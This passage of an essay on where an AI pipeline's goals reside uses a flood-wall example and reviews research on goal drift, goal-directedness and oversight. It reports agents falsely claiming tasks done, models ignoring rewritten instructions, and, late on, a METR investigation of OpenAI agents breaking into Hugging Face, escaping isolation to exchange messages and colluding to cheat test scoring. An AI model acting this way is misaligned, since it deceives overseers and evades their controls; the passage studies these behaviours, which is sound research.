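The planner may also have more aims of its own than this division assumes, because training could leave a model with leanings that nobody asked for. Some would be harmless, such as never recommending anything illegal, but others could change what the city builds. Suppose the finished wall is worth only 51 million euros, or 1.7 million for each of the 30 weeks, and the model that plans and evaluates overrates concrete by a fifth. It values the wall at 2.04 million a week, more than the drains at 1.8 million, so the crew starts work. After two weeks, the correct figure is 51 million divided by the remaining 28 weeks, or 1.82 million. Even an unbiased model applying the city's own standard would now finish the wall, though it would have rejected it at the start.

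## Whether traces left in the world amount to a goal

A half-built wall influences what the next planner does, even if that planner has no bias towards concrete. All four views accept this, and their first disagreement is about what the wall contributes. A trace of earlier activity can give a later agent information about the past, an instruction, or an end. Footprints in snow show that someone walked this way. An arrow scratched on a tree is an instruction to turn left. A note reading "get to the hut before dark" provides an end, which a walker can still pursue after a rockfall has blocked the path and made the arrow useless.

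The same information can serve almost any goal. A friend can follow a hiker's footprints to bring her a forgotten coat, and a thief can follow them to steal her rucksack. If the wall is like the footprints, the goal of finishing it has to come from somewhere else, and the extended-mind view loses much of its support. If the wall is like the note, the pipeline may have a goal of its own that lasts from one Monday to the next.

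### A trail in place of a memory

The most direct evidence that traces can replace memory comes from *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, in which Martin, Mince and colleagues trained small programs to find their way around a grid. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees something about the past. In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees a folded corner, she must earlier have seen the page unfolded. In symbols, an observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if there is an earlier time t′ for which

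P(O(t′) = o′ | O(t) = o) = 1

where O(t) is what the agent observes at time t. The city's surveys fit this definition. If this week's survey shows 480 metres of new wall, an earlier one must have shown less. An old railway embankment on the same line wouldn't count, because the pipeline never saw the site without it, although planners would use the embankment in the same way.

The main theorem concerns an agent's history, the sequence of its observations and actions. Suppose a history H contains m observations, among them an artifact and the earlier observation that it guarantees. Deleting that earlier observation gives a history H′ with m − 1 observations, and

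I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation as well as the full one. To prove it, Martin and colleagues split the information in H into two parts:

I(O(t+1); H) = I(O(t+1); H′) + I(O(t+1); O(t′) | H′)

The last term is what the deleted observation adds for someone who already has everything else. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines what the deleted observation was. If a history contains several artifacts that guarantee different observations, one can delete all of those observations.

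The theorem does not involve goals or rewards, so it holds equally for an agent trying to finish a wall and one trying to knock it down.

In the experiments, a learner had to find an unmarked goal cell on a 13 by 13 grid. Each cell had its own faint speckled pattern, and the learner could see at most the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the learner back to the start, and every other move earned nothing. The simpler learners scored each of the four possible moves with a weighted sum of the pixels they saw. The number of weights per move measured a learner's memory, though learners with fewer weights also saw a smaller area.

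A learner with 16 weights per move reached the goal about 6,467 times on average when the shortest path was visible on the floor, while a learner with 64 weights and no path reached it about 1,921 times. By this measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights per move.

The shortest path leads to the goal, so someone might suspect that it carried the end as well. But other marks helped too, including some that led nowhere:

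| Marks on the floor | Weights per move | Average times the learner reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 6,434 |
| The learner's own fading trail | 256 | 7,599 |
| Landmarks such as a diamond and a ring | 256 | 7,657 |
| A path made by random moves | 256 | 8,292 |

In each of the last three rows, a learner with less memory did significantly better than the larger learner without marks. Some of the simpler learners even benefited from a path that headed towards the goal and then veered away. A random walk has no destination, and the landmarks don't record anyone's route. These marks probably helped by making places easier to tell apart, so a trace can replace memory without encoding a purpose.

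The fading trail is most like the flood wall, because the learner made it by moving around and got no reward for making it. The evidence for it is also the weakest. With 400 weights, the result was significant only at the 0.11 level, not the 0.05 level the researchers required, and the learner averaged slightly below one with 576 weights and no trail.

The learners also kept their trained weights from one attempt to the next and went on improving them, so they were not stateless components. The experimenters made one cell the goal by fixing the reward. If a learner had lost its weights after every attempt, even the shortest path marked on the floor would not have guided it to that cell.

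### A cook that stores no plans

A program can use traces without any training if its designers build in conventions for reading them. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) describes Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. At each step, Toast chooses some food that is already cooking and looks up the action that would move that food to the next stage. If the action needs a tool, Toast picks a clean one, or washes one first if none is clean. It stores no plan. In one run, it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast and set the table. It started the toast while butter melted for the omelette, then came back to the omelette once the butter was ready.

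Toast has to know which eggs it is already cooking. In the first version, any broken egg belonged to a job. In a later version, an egg belonged to a job if it was on the counter or in the pan, while idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator. An egg on the counter thus works as an instruction, but only for a cook that follows this convention. In a household where people leave their shopping on the counter, an egg there would not mean that a job was under way.

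The convention also keeps the cook on one job long enough to finish it. Agre and Horswill point out that a cook that chose among uncooked eggs in no particular order might keep starting new ones and never finish any. In the flood wall case, no convention keeps the planner working on the wall, but the cost of finishing it falls as work proceeds, which has much the same effect.

Their formal model shows what the egg doesn't hold. An egg in the model goes through five stages: fresh, broken, beaten, cooked and burnt. At each stage only one action moves it forward. If s is the egg's present stage and G is the set of stages that satisfy the goal, the cook's rule is

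- if s is in G, do nothing;
- otherwise, take the one action that moves the egg forward.

An egg in a hot pan is on its way to being burnt as much as to being cooked. The egg's stage determines the cook's next action, but the cook stops only because of the goal, G, which isn't in the egg. Customers order the dish, and the program defines when a dish is finished.

The wall has the same limitation. When it reaches 1,200 metres, the crew could still extend it along the high ground, but the planner stops proposing more wall because it works out that more would protect nothing.

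Agre and Horswill write that in familiar kitchens and workshops, "it is almost as if these surroundings were an extension of one's mind". Their cooking program, Toast, makes this plausible for keeping track of progress, but it gives no reason to think that the kitchen also holds the goal of making an omelette.

Termites, the original example of stigmergy, need even less than Toast does. A heap of mud prompts a termite to add to it, but the response comes from the termite, and a beetle walking over the same heap wouldn't add to it. Ants that follow a scent trail to food likewise already have an interest in food. If a colony has the goal of building a nest, as Pettit's idea of an organic agent would allow, it has that goal because of both the heaps and the insects' fixed responses. A planner's response to a half-built wall is much less fixed, since the city can change that response by rewriting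 one sentence.

### A goal in a saved file

Engineers can also put the goal itself into the world state. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system in which a language model first turns a user's request into a series of stages, each with a check that a computer can run. One saved object holds the goal, the stages, the point reached, the history and a definition of "done". A scheduler then starts a fresh session, which loads the object, does one piece of work, runs the check, saves the result and ends. The system may report success only if every check along the way has run and passed.

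Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with two other systems on 70 coding tasks, running each task five times with each of three models, for 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its runs. Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own mistakes and tries again, did so in 8.10%. StateFlow, which also moves through stages but can report completion without passing a check, did so in 25.05%.

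These results measure honesty and provide little evidence about whether a purpose survives a long series of fresh sessions. Fifty of the tasks required repairs to real open-source software, and Goal-Autopilot completed none of them within its ten-minute limit. Across all the tasks, it stopped without claiming success 928 times. In 866 of those cases, an audit had rejected the plan before the agent did any work.

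In three failures from an earlier round, a weak model garbled the request while turning it into stages. One user wanted a file named "hello.py", but the checks asked for "hellopy.py". Another wanted a program that rejected several kinds of unsafe file path, but the plan reduced this to a single check for an error message, which the agent satisfied with one line of code. The agent met the faulty checks and reported success. This is good evidence that the file contained a goal, because the agent worked toward what the file specified even when the user wanted something else. The checks played the same role as G in the cooking example, but this time they were in the world state.

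The file had this influence because Deng's software loads it at the start of every session and won't let the agent finish until its checks pass. If no program opened the file, it would only be a record of what someone once wanted. *StateHarness* (2026) describes a similar design. In it, a fresh session gets the goal from stored task state and reviews another agent's work for overlooked information or unproductive habits.

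### Inheriting another agent's work

In Deng's system, the file and the checks largely determine what a fresh session does. The case is harder when a model has a written goal but inherits work directed at a different one. Researchers have studied this as part of goal drift, the tendency of an agent to depart from the goal in its instructions.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. In one test, the instructions told the agent to minimise its portfolio companies' carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first, until the fund passed a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse the models were at switching back, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted. The models were more likely to keep the old high-emission stocks than to buy new ones.

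Arike and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly copying the pattern of earlier behaviour. Distance from the instructions doesn't seem to explain most of the drift, because the models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's replies and tool use in that phase with strings of random characters, longer phases led to more drift, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

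If a model copies the pattern in its record, it might also copy a pattern that some other agent left there. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in the same simulated fund, mostly with models from 2025. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

so a fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. The goal was now profit, and messages from stakeholders pressed the agent to care about the environment instead. Working from the start, the newer models stayed at or near zero for 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the drift and generally made it worse, although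 their instructions still set the goal of profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to pursuing profit.

A purpose seems to have passed from one agent to another through a record, although the stakeholders kept sending messages after the handover. The record also included GPT-4o-mini's messages and decisions, in the place where a model would normally find its own. A planner in the flood wall case, by contrast, gets a survey of the site but no transcript of earlier Mondays.

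Another test is more informative about the state of the world. GPT-4o-mini bought low-emission stocks for 32 steps as a temporary goal and continued for ten steps after it should have switched to profit. Then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, because the instructions explicitly covered the entire budget. But a model that had adopted the environmental goal would have bought more low-emission stocks, and these models only kept the ones already in the portfolio.

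Models don't always follow a written goal either. When the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to set the environmental goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers. Results also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models that inherited a drifted record recovered fully.

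*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the flood wall example because its agents inherited earlier work without its history. The study collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a programming task complete but the result failed hidden tests. A fresh agent then received the original request and the flawed work, with no hint that anything was wrong. All five models tested did worse than when they started the same tasks from scratch. On one set of tasks, the success rate of Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0%, and that of GPT-6-Sol from 65.6% to 33.5%.

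The agents tended to keep to the scope of the work they inherited. Some files needed changes that the first agent hadn't made. Starting from scratch, the models changed such files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs, but after inheriting the flawed work they did so in only 6.7% to 15.0%. They often opened these files without changing them. No agent threw the inherited work away and started again. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the tests it could see, submitted the work without changing any files and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

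Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias and say that the agents use the inherited work, instead of the request, to define what remains to be done. If that is literally true, unfinished work can redefine a goal even when the original goal is written down. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents were still trying to satisfy the request and wrongly believed the inherited work already did. On DeepSWE, the larger of the two sets of tasks, the typical inherited program passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so it would have looked finished. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it, which suggests that it was still trying to satisfy the request.

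In the city's case, the equivalent would be a wall that spans the whole gap but is half a metre too low. A planner might well move on to the drains, and nobody would conclude that it had adopted the goal of building low walls. To find out whether existing work alone can give an agent a goal, researchers would have to leave out the request as well and ask new agents only for the most useful next change.

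Even text in the environment depends for its effect on the preferences of the model that reads it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) presents evidence that comments in a code base can lead agents to break their instructions. The agents broke an instruction more readily when it conflicted with something the model already favoured, such as security or privacy, than when it protected it. A false warning about security could therefore pull an agent away from a legitimate task, while a comment in favour of convenience would have less effect.

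### How much of the end each carrier holds

To finish a project, an agent needs to know what to do next and where to stop. It also needs some reason for the work to cope with surprises. The three carriers in the flood wall case supply these to different degrees.

| Carrier | Next step | Where to stop | Reason for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written order | The reader works it out | In the order | From the reader, unless the order gives one |
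| Orange stakes | In the stakes, for a reader who knows the convention | At the last stake | From the reader |
| Unfinished wall | The reader works it out from the gap | From the reader | From the reader |

The written order contains the most information about the goal. It specifies a finished wall of 1,200 metres, so a planner could use it to choose a new method if the crew's machinery broke down. The planner still has to understand the order and be disposed to follow it, which isn't guaranteed, as the models that ignored their rewritten instructions show. The stakes are less help when circumstances change. If a landslide buried part of the line, a planner that knew only the convention would have no basis for choosing another route.

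The bare wall contains the least information about a goal, but other unfinished work can contain more. A half-written program often comes with tests that fail until the missing parts are written, and a new agent can use them to tell when the work is done. The tests are more like a written order than like the wall, because someone wrote them to define success.

When an agent continues work from a trace, this is weak evidence that the trace contained a goal. The evidence gets weaker as the agent gets more capable, because a more capable agent can guess a goal that the trace doesn't contain. The *Paralastor* wasp can continue a mud funnel only because each stage triggers a fixed response. A strong language model could see a row of posts in a field, guess that someone was building a fence, and finish it.

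## How to test whether the whole pipeline pursues a goal

The four views also disagree about whether any single system has the goal of finishing the wall. Even if the concrete can't supply that goal alone, the components and the site might have it together. Most attempts to test such claims start from behaviour and work out what we would predict if the system had the goal.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

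The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict what its beliefs and desires would lead it to do. Another way to predict its behavior is to take the physical stance and work from its makeup and the laws of physics.

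In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, describes a behavioural sense of wanting, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is happening inside it. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

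A river also seems to want things in this sense, though hardly anyone thinks it wants to reach the sea. It continues what it began, because fast water wears its channel deeper and the deeper channel draws in more water. It also gets past obstacles. If a landslide blocks the valley, the river rises behind it, spills over the lowest point and carries on to the sea. The flood wall might be a similar case of path dependence, in which each week's work makes the same work more likely next week and nothing aims at the result.

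But suppose the river forks, and the steeper branch ends in a desert basin while the gentler one leads to the sea. Most of the water takes the steeper branch, because what lies 50 kilometres downstream doesn't affect which way it flows at the fork. A traveller with a map who wanted to reach the sea would take the gentler branch. The planner is more like the traveller, because it works out what a finished wall would do before it proposes another 40 metres. This is good evidence that each Monday's planner is aiming at something, but it doesn't yet show that the series of planners as a whole is.

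A language model that gives a good plan for X when asked about X will usually give an equally good plan for Y when asked about Y, so its skill at getting past obstacles needn't mean that it wants either. A larger system might still want X if it includes software that keeps asking the model how to bring X about. The pipeline is such a system, but its fixed question is about useful works, not a wall.

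### Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a table that gives an output for each input. As an agent, it chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

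P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, its path was much more probable under the device description. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. On another path, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, and it was classified as an agent only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal.

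An observer using this method would learn very little from an ordinary run of Mondays, because the mechanical rule "extend the longest unfinished structure", the goal of closing the gap and the goal of choosing the most useful works all predict 30 weeks of wall equally well. The observer needs weeks in which these descriptions predict different choices. If soft ground slowed the crew, only the goal of useful works would predict a switch to the drains. Suppose the pipeline has a 90% chance of choosing the drains if it pursues useful works, and a 10% chance if it pursues closing the gap. One week in which it chooses the drains then multiplies the odds of useful works over closing the gap by 9, and two such independent weeks multiply them by 81.

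A single steady aim of doing useful works explains both the wall and the drains, though an observer could still insist that the pipeline first had the goal of closing the gap and then switched to another.

### Whether the system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes systems that do the best thing only by accident, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

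Their example is a mouse on ice with a square to its left and another to its right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, these chances would swap. A mouse that wanted the cheese and knew about the change would then choose left.

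A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the machine on in cold rooms if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They take the same view of most trained programs whose weights no longer change. A language model's weights are also fixed, but it can read about a change in the survey. The planner would stop proposing a wall if the survey stated that water would seep under any wall on this soil, so the pipeline passes the test, unlike the river at the fork.

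Kenton and colleagues' method can also separate what a system values for itself from what it values as a means. The experimenter cuts the link between a thing and its effects, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in that thing. The new reservoir upstream cuts the link between the flood wall and flooding, and the planner stops building, so the wall was only a means. A pipeline whose code enforced a written order to build the wall would keep building, and the wall would seem to matter for its own sake.

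The method is less help in deciding whether the planners from different Mondays are one agent, because it assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same objective. If we model every planner as trying to reduce the city's total flood damage, they all count as one agent. But a person and a robot assistant with a shared objective would also count as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is a mistake. If each planner tries only to get a high score for its own week, the planners count as separate agents.

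Actor-critic systems, which are common in machine learning, raise a similar problem. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither tries to maximise the reward, but the combined system seems to. Kenton and colleagues draw one diagram that shows the actor and critic as two agents and a simpler one that shows a single agent, and they accept both as accurate.

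Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain when the simpler diagram is legitimate. A group counts as a collective agent if a model with a single goal-directed agent faithfully simplifies the detailed causal model and predicts what the group does. They exclude trivial agents like the rock, because anything optimally pursues a goal that values every outcome equally. They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent unless at least one of its parts is, although the group can have a goal that none of its parts has, as the actor and critic show.

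The planner isn't like the rock, so the pipeline could be a collective agent. We could test this by looking for behaviour that makes sense only over many weeks. A single agent with a year-long goal would sometimes accept a worse result this Monday to improve later decisions, for example by paying for soil tests or leaving a warning about a drain in the survey. Neither counts towards answering the Monday question. If the pipeline never does such things, even when they would clearly help later, the model of one long-lived agent makes wrong predictions, and a series of separate planners fits better.

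### Scoring how well a goal fits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They pick a possible goal and predict how a system would act if it pursued that goal with a certain competence but was otherwise as random as possible. Then they find the level of competence that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how far this improves on random guessing. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

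MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a choice, s is what the system knew when it made that choice, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the choices, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and each m is a set of predictions for one level of competence. For a single choice,

m(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where U is the expected value of an option, the sum covers all the options d′, and β stands for competence. If β is zero the predicted choice is random, and the higher β is, the more reliably the predicted choice serves the goal. In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. This gives a score of 0.19 using natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits, whereas a mouse that always went to the cheese would score one bit.

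Suppose the city tries the pipeline on ten sites. Each time it offers two plans, only one of which would close the gap, and the stakes are equal, with +1 for the right plan and −1 for the wrong one. The pipeline chooses the right plan nine times in ten. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 3, which predicts the right plan with probability 0.9, and the score for each choice is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

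or 5.3 bits over the ten choices, out of a possible ten. Now the city shuffles the surveys, so that the pipeline reads about one site while choosing for another. It gets the right plan half the time, the best β is zero, and the score is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.5) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 bits

The drop shows that the pipeline needs the world state to serve the goal, but not that the goal is in the world state. A taxi driver with a map of the wrong city would get lost while still wanting to reach the station. Martin and colleagues' finding that marks on a floor can replace memory has the same limitation. Ten choices are also rather few, since coin tosses would get at least nine right about once in 93 attempts.

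The score can favour a goal that is too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues had a program head for a target area in a grid. When they enlarged the area, the program's score for the true goal fell, because the area was easier to reach by luck. But the program always went to the nearest part, so its score for reaching just that part stayed high. Suppose the city offers four projects each Monday, three of them equally useful, and the pipeline always picks the wall, which is one of the three. A pipeline that only aimed to do something useful would pick the wall a third of the time, so that goal scores log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits a week. The goal of building the wall scores two bits, even though the pipeline might only be breaking ties in the wall's favour.

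MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. The planner can keep the streets dry only by changing what stands on the riverbank, so it would score at least as high for the state of the riverbank as for dry streets, even if its only goal were dry streets.

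Later researchers have tried to separate effort from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it performs at random. A planner that is bad at estimating costs could still score 1 if it did its best. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score. By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the same 0.53 bits to a pipeline that chose the wrong plan nine times in ten as to one that chose the right plan nine times in ten.

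Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Its movements couldn't show that it was trying to get there, and the same is true of a river whose every branch leads to the sea. They also ask whether a mouse that goes to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

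The flood wall pipeline's goal might likewise be this wall, any barrier across the gap, dry streets or useful works in general. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that watching one undisturbed project can't show which it is. But the city can create circumstances in which these goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Three changes to the flood wall

Suppose it is week 13, with 480 metres standing. The city keeps the same Monday question and tries three interventions on separate copies of the project, perhaps in simulation:

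1. It replaces every model and keeps the site.
2. It keeps the models and substitutes an identical site where nobody has built anything.
3. It keeps both but blocks the wall's route. Archaeologists find a Roman cemetery on the line, so the wall can cross the gap only by a detour that adds 160 metres.

If the only alternative to the wall is the drains, worth 1.8 million euros a week, all three interventions will seem to reveal a goal. The new models will continue the wall because it is worth 3.3 million a week. The old models will start again on the empty site because a new wall is worth 2 million a week. At the cemetery, the pipeline will build around the obstacle because the remaining 880 metres will take 22 weeks, which still makes the wall worth 2.7 million a week. In each case the wall is worth more than the drains, so the pipeline could choose it without having a goal of finishing it.

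The city should therefore add a rival scheme worth 4 million a week. A pipeline that selects works only for their usefulness will always choose the rival, while one that pursues the goal of closing the gap may reject it.

| Where the goal of closing the gap is | New models, same site | Same models, empty site | Same models and site, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the components | Choose the rival, unless they share the goal | Start a wall | Build around the cemetery |
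| In the world state | Continue the wall | Choose the rival | Build around the cemetery |
| In the two together | Continue only if they read the site as the old models did | Choose the rival | Build around the cemetery |
| Nowhere, with only path dependence | Choose the rival | Choose the rival | Choose the rival |

The flood wall pipeline would choose the rival every time, as in the last row. This is evidence against the pipeline having a goal of closing the gap, but not against it having a goal of doing useful works, which would lead to the same choices.

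If the software enforced a written order and the order stayed with the original site, the results would match the second row. The code that enforces the order would be partly responsible for those results, and the first intervention leaves that code in place. Menon and colleagues' handovers in the simulated fund were a partial version of the first intervention, but the new models also had written instructions and a transcript of earlier decisions.

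If the new models interpret the site just as the old ones did, the first intervention can't show whether the goal is in the world state alone or in the world state and the models together. The city should therefore try models from several developers, and perhaps some much simpler planning software. It should also vary the rival's value, because a system can have a goal and still give it up for a good enough alternative. A pipeline that turned down 4 million for the wall's 3.3 million but accepted 10 million might still have a goal, just as a person might abandon a half-written novel for a very good job.

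A pipeline could also turn down the rival for a reason that has little to do with closing the gap. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs anyway, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. A half-built wall could attract a planner in the same way. Blocking the route helps to detect this, because a planner merely drawn to the half-built wall has no particular reason to find a good way around the cemetery.

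### Where to draw the boundary

Whether the pipeline supplies its own goal depends on whether the file containing the Monday question counts as part of it. The three interventions give the same results either way, since redrawing the boundary doesn't change what the pipeline does.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem affects every part of agency. To decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose its boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. They conclude that we can measure agency only relative to a set of such choices, which they call a reference frame.

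*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of our perspective rather than of the system. But a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to the car beside it, and each has a correct value. Once someone has specified whether the Monday question is inside the pipeline and which goal is under test, the results can be right or wrong, though they can't show which boundary to use.

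One way to choose a boundary is to look for one that the system maintains itself. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests defining an agent as a physical system that sets and maintains its own stable causal borders, and whose actions originate inside them. An animal fits this definition well, but the pipeline doesn't, because the city decides which programs the pipeline includes and starts them every week. Rupert, who looks for a lasting core, would instead draw the boundary around the mechanisms that work together on many tasks.

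Another way is to check whether the parts do more together than they would separately. Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measured this in a guessing game played by language models that couldn't talk to one another. The method separates real cooperation from patterns over time that only look like it. When Riedl gave the players different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement one another in pursuit of the shared goal. The flood wall planners' proposals would also be closely related from week to week, but that could be simply because every planner sees the same concrete.

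Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's activity to recover a rough map of the grid, the location of the goal and some of the moves the model was planning. A similar study might find a representation of the finished wall in the planner while it was working on a Monday. The method wouldn't work on a Thursday, when the planner isn't running and only its stored weights, the files and the 480 metres of concrete are there to examine.

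## What depends on whether the pipeline has the goal

An engineer who knows the Monday question, the survey and the cost of the remaining work can predict what the pipeline will build without deciding whether it has a goal. Attributing a goal to the pipeline could still matter if doing so helped us work out how to correct or test it, how dangerous it might become, or who should answer for the damage it does.

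### Stopping the wall

Suppose in week 13 the city decides to keep an open riverbank instead. Officials assume the purpose is in the models, so they replace the planner and the evaluator with models from another company. But the new models read the same survey and propose another 40 metres, as in the first of the three interventions. The table shows how other changes would turn out, assuming the drains are still worth 1.8 million euros a week.

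| Change in week 13 | Value of the wall per week of work | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 3.3 million | More wall |
| Old surveys deleted | 3.3 million | More wall |
| Wall demolished | 2.0 million | The same wall, from the beginning |
| Benefit of closing the gap falls to 30 million | 1.7 million | Drains |
| Crew slows to 20 metres a week | 1.7 million | Drains |

A change to the site ends the wall project only if it makes finishing the wall worse value than the drains. Demolishing what has been built doesn't do this, because it only returns the site to its condition in the first week, when the wall was already the best project. Deleting the old surveys doesn't end the project either, because the next surveyor finds the concrete again.

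Rewording the question takes less work, but to keep the riverbank open, the city has to rule out any barrier across the gap. If it forbids only the river wall, the planner could propose an earth bank a few metres behind it. The bank would prevent the same 60 million euros of damage, and if it also took 30 weeks to build, it would still rank above the drains.

If the city had also kept a written order, it would need to withdraw the order and any copies. Otherwise the planner might follow the old instruction instead of answering the new question, much as some models that Menon and colleagues tested kept pursuing an earlier goal.

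Erasing a record can also fail in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to cheat the test's scoring. Unlike the memoryless flood wall planners, many of these agents ran for days and could draw on their own earlier work.

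Other agents had used a similar message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the software behind it, which erased all the messages. It restarted its tests the next day, and by 8 July the new agents had set up boards of their own. The agent that started the busiest board didn't know that other agents had started one about five hours earlier.

The wipe removed the messages, but a board was still useful to the new agents. They shared the software through which they could leave messages, and many went looking for help because their tasks turned out to be impossible. The models may also have learned the habit in training, where OpenAI says its agents had used such boards since May. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we don't know from it how much each cause contributed.

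In the city's case, saying that the whole pipeline has the goal might discourage officials from looking for it only in the models. But they would still need the causal description to decide whether to change the question, the order or the site.

### Approving the work every week

The city could instead require an official to approve each week's order. The official could then stop work on the wall on any Monday without editing a file, as long as the crew doesn't work without approval. If unanswered requests go through automatically, the safeguard stops working once the official stops reading them.

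Even an official who reads the requests may approve a wall without considering it as a whole. Each request covers 40 metres of wall and gives a price and a comparison with the drains. The wall is the better choice by the city's standard, so the official agrees with the evaluator 30 times in a row.

Now suppose that the closed wall would push floodwater into the town downstream and cause 40 million euros of damage there, which the survey doesn't mention. If the city gives that damage the same weight as its own, the wall is worth only 20 million overall. That is 0.67 million for each of the 30 weeks, far less than the drains. But with w weeks of work left, the wall is worth

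20 / w million euros a week

and this passes 1.8 million once w has fallen to 11. An official who learned about the town in week one should refuse the wall. One who learned about it after 19 weeks of building, and applied exactly the same standard, should let the crew finish.

Weekly approval therefore has the most influence at the start, when the request looks least important. The city would do better to have someone approve or reject the whole 1,200 metres before the crew builds the first 40, and review that decision when the facts change. This would also make it easier to say whose goal the wall is. If officials have knowingly chosen to close the gap, we can attribute that goal to the city without finding it in the pipeline.

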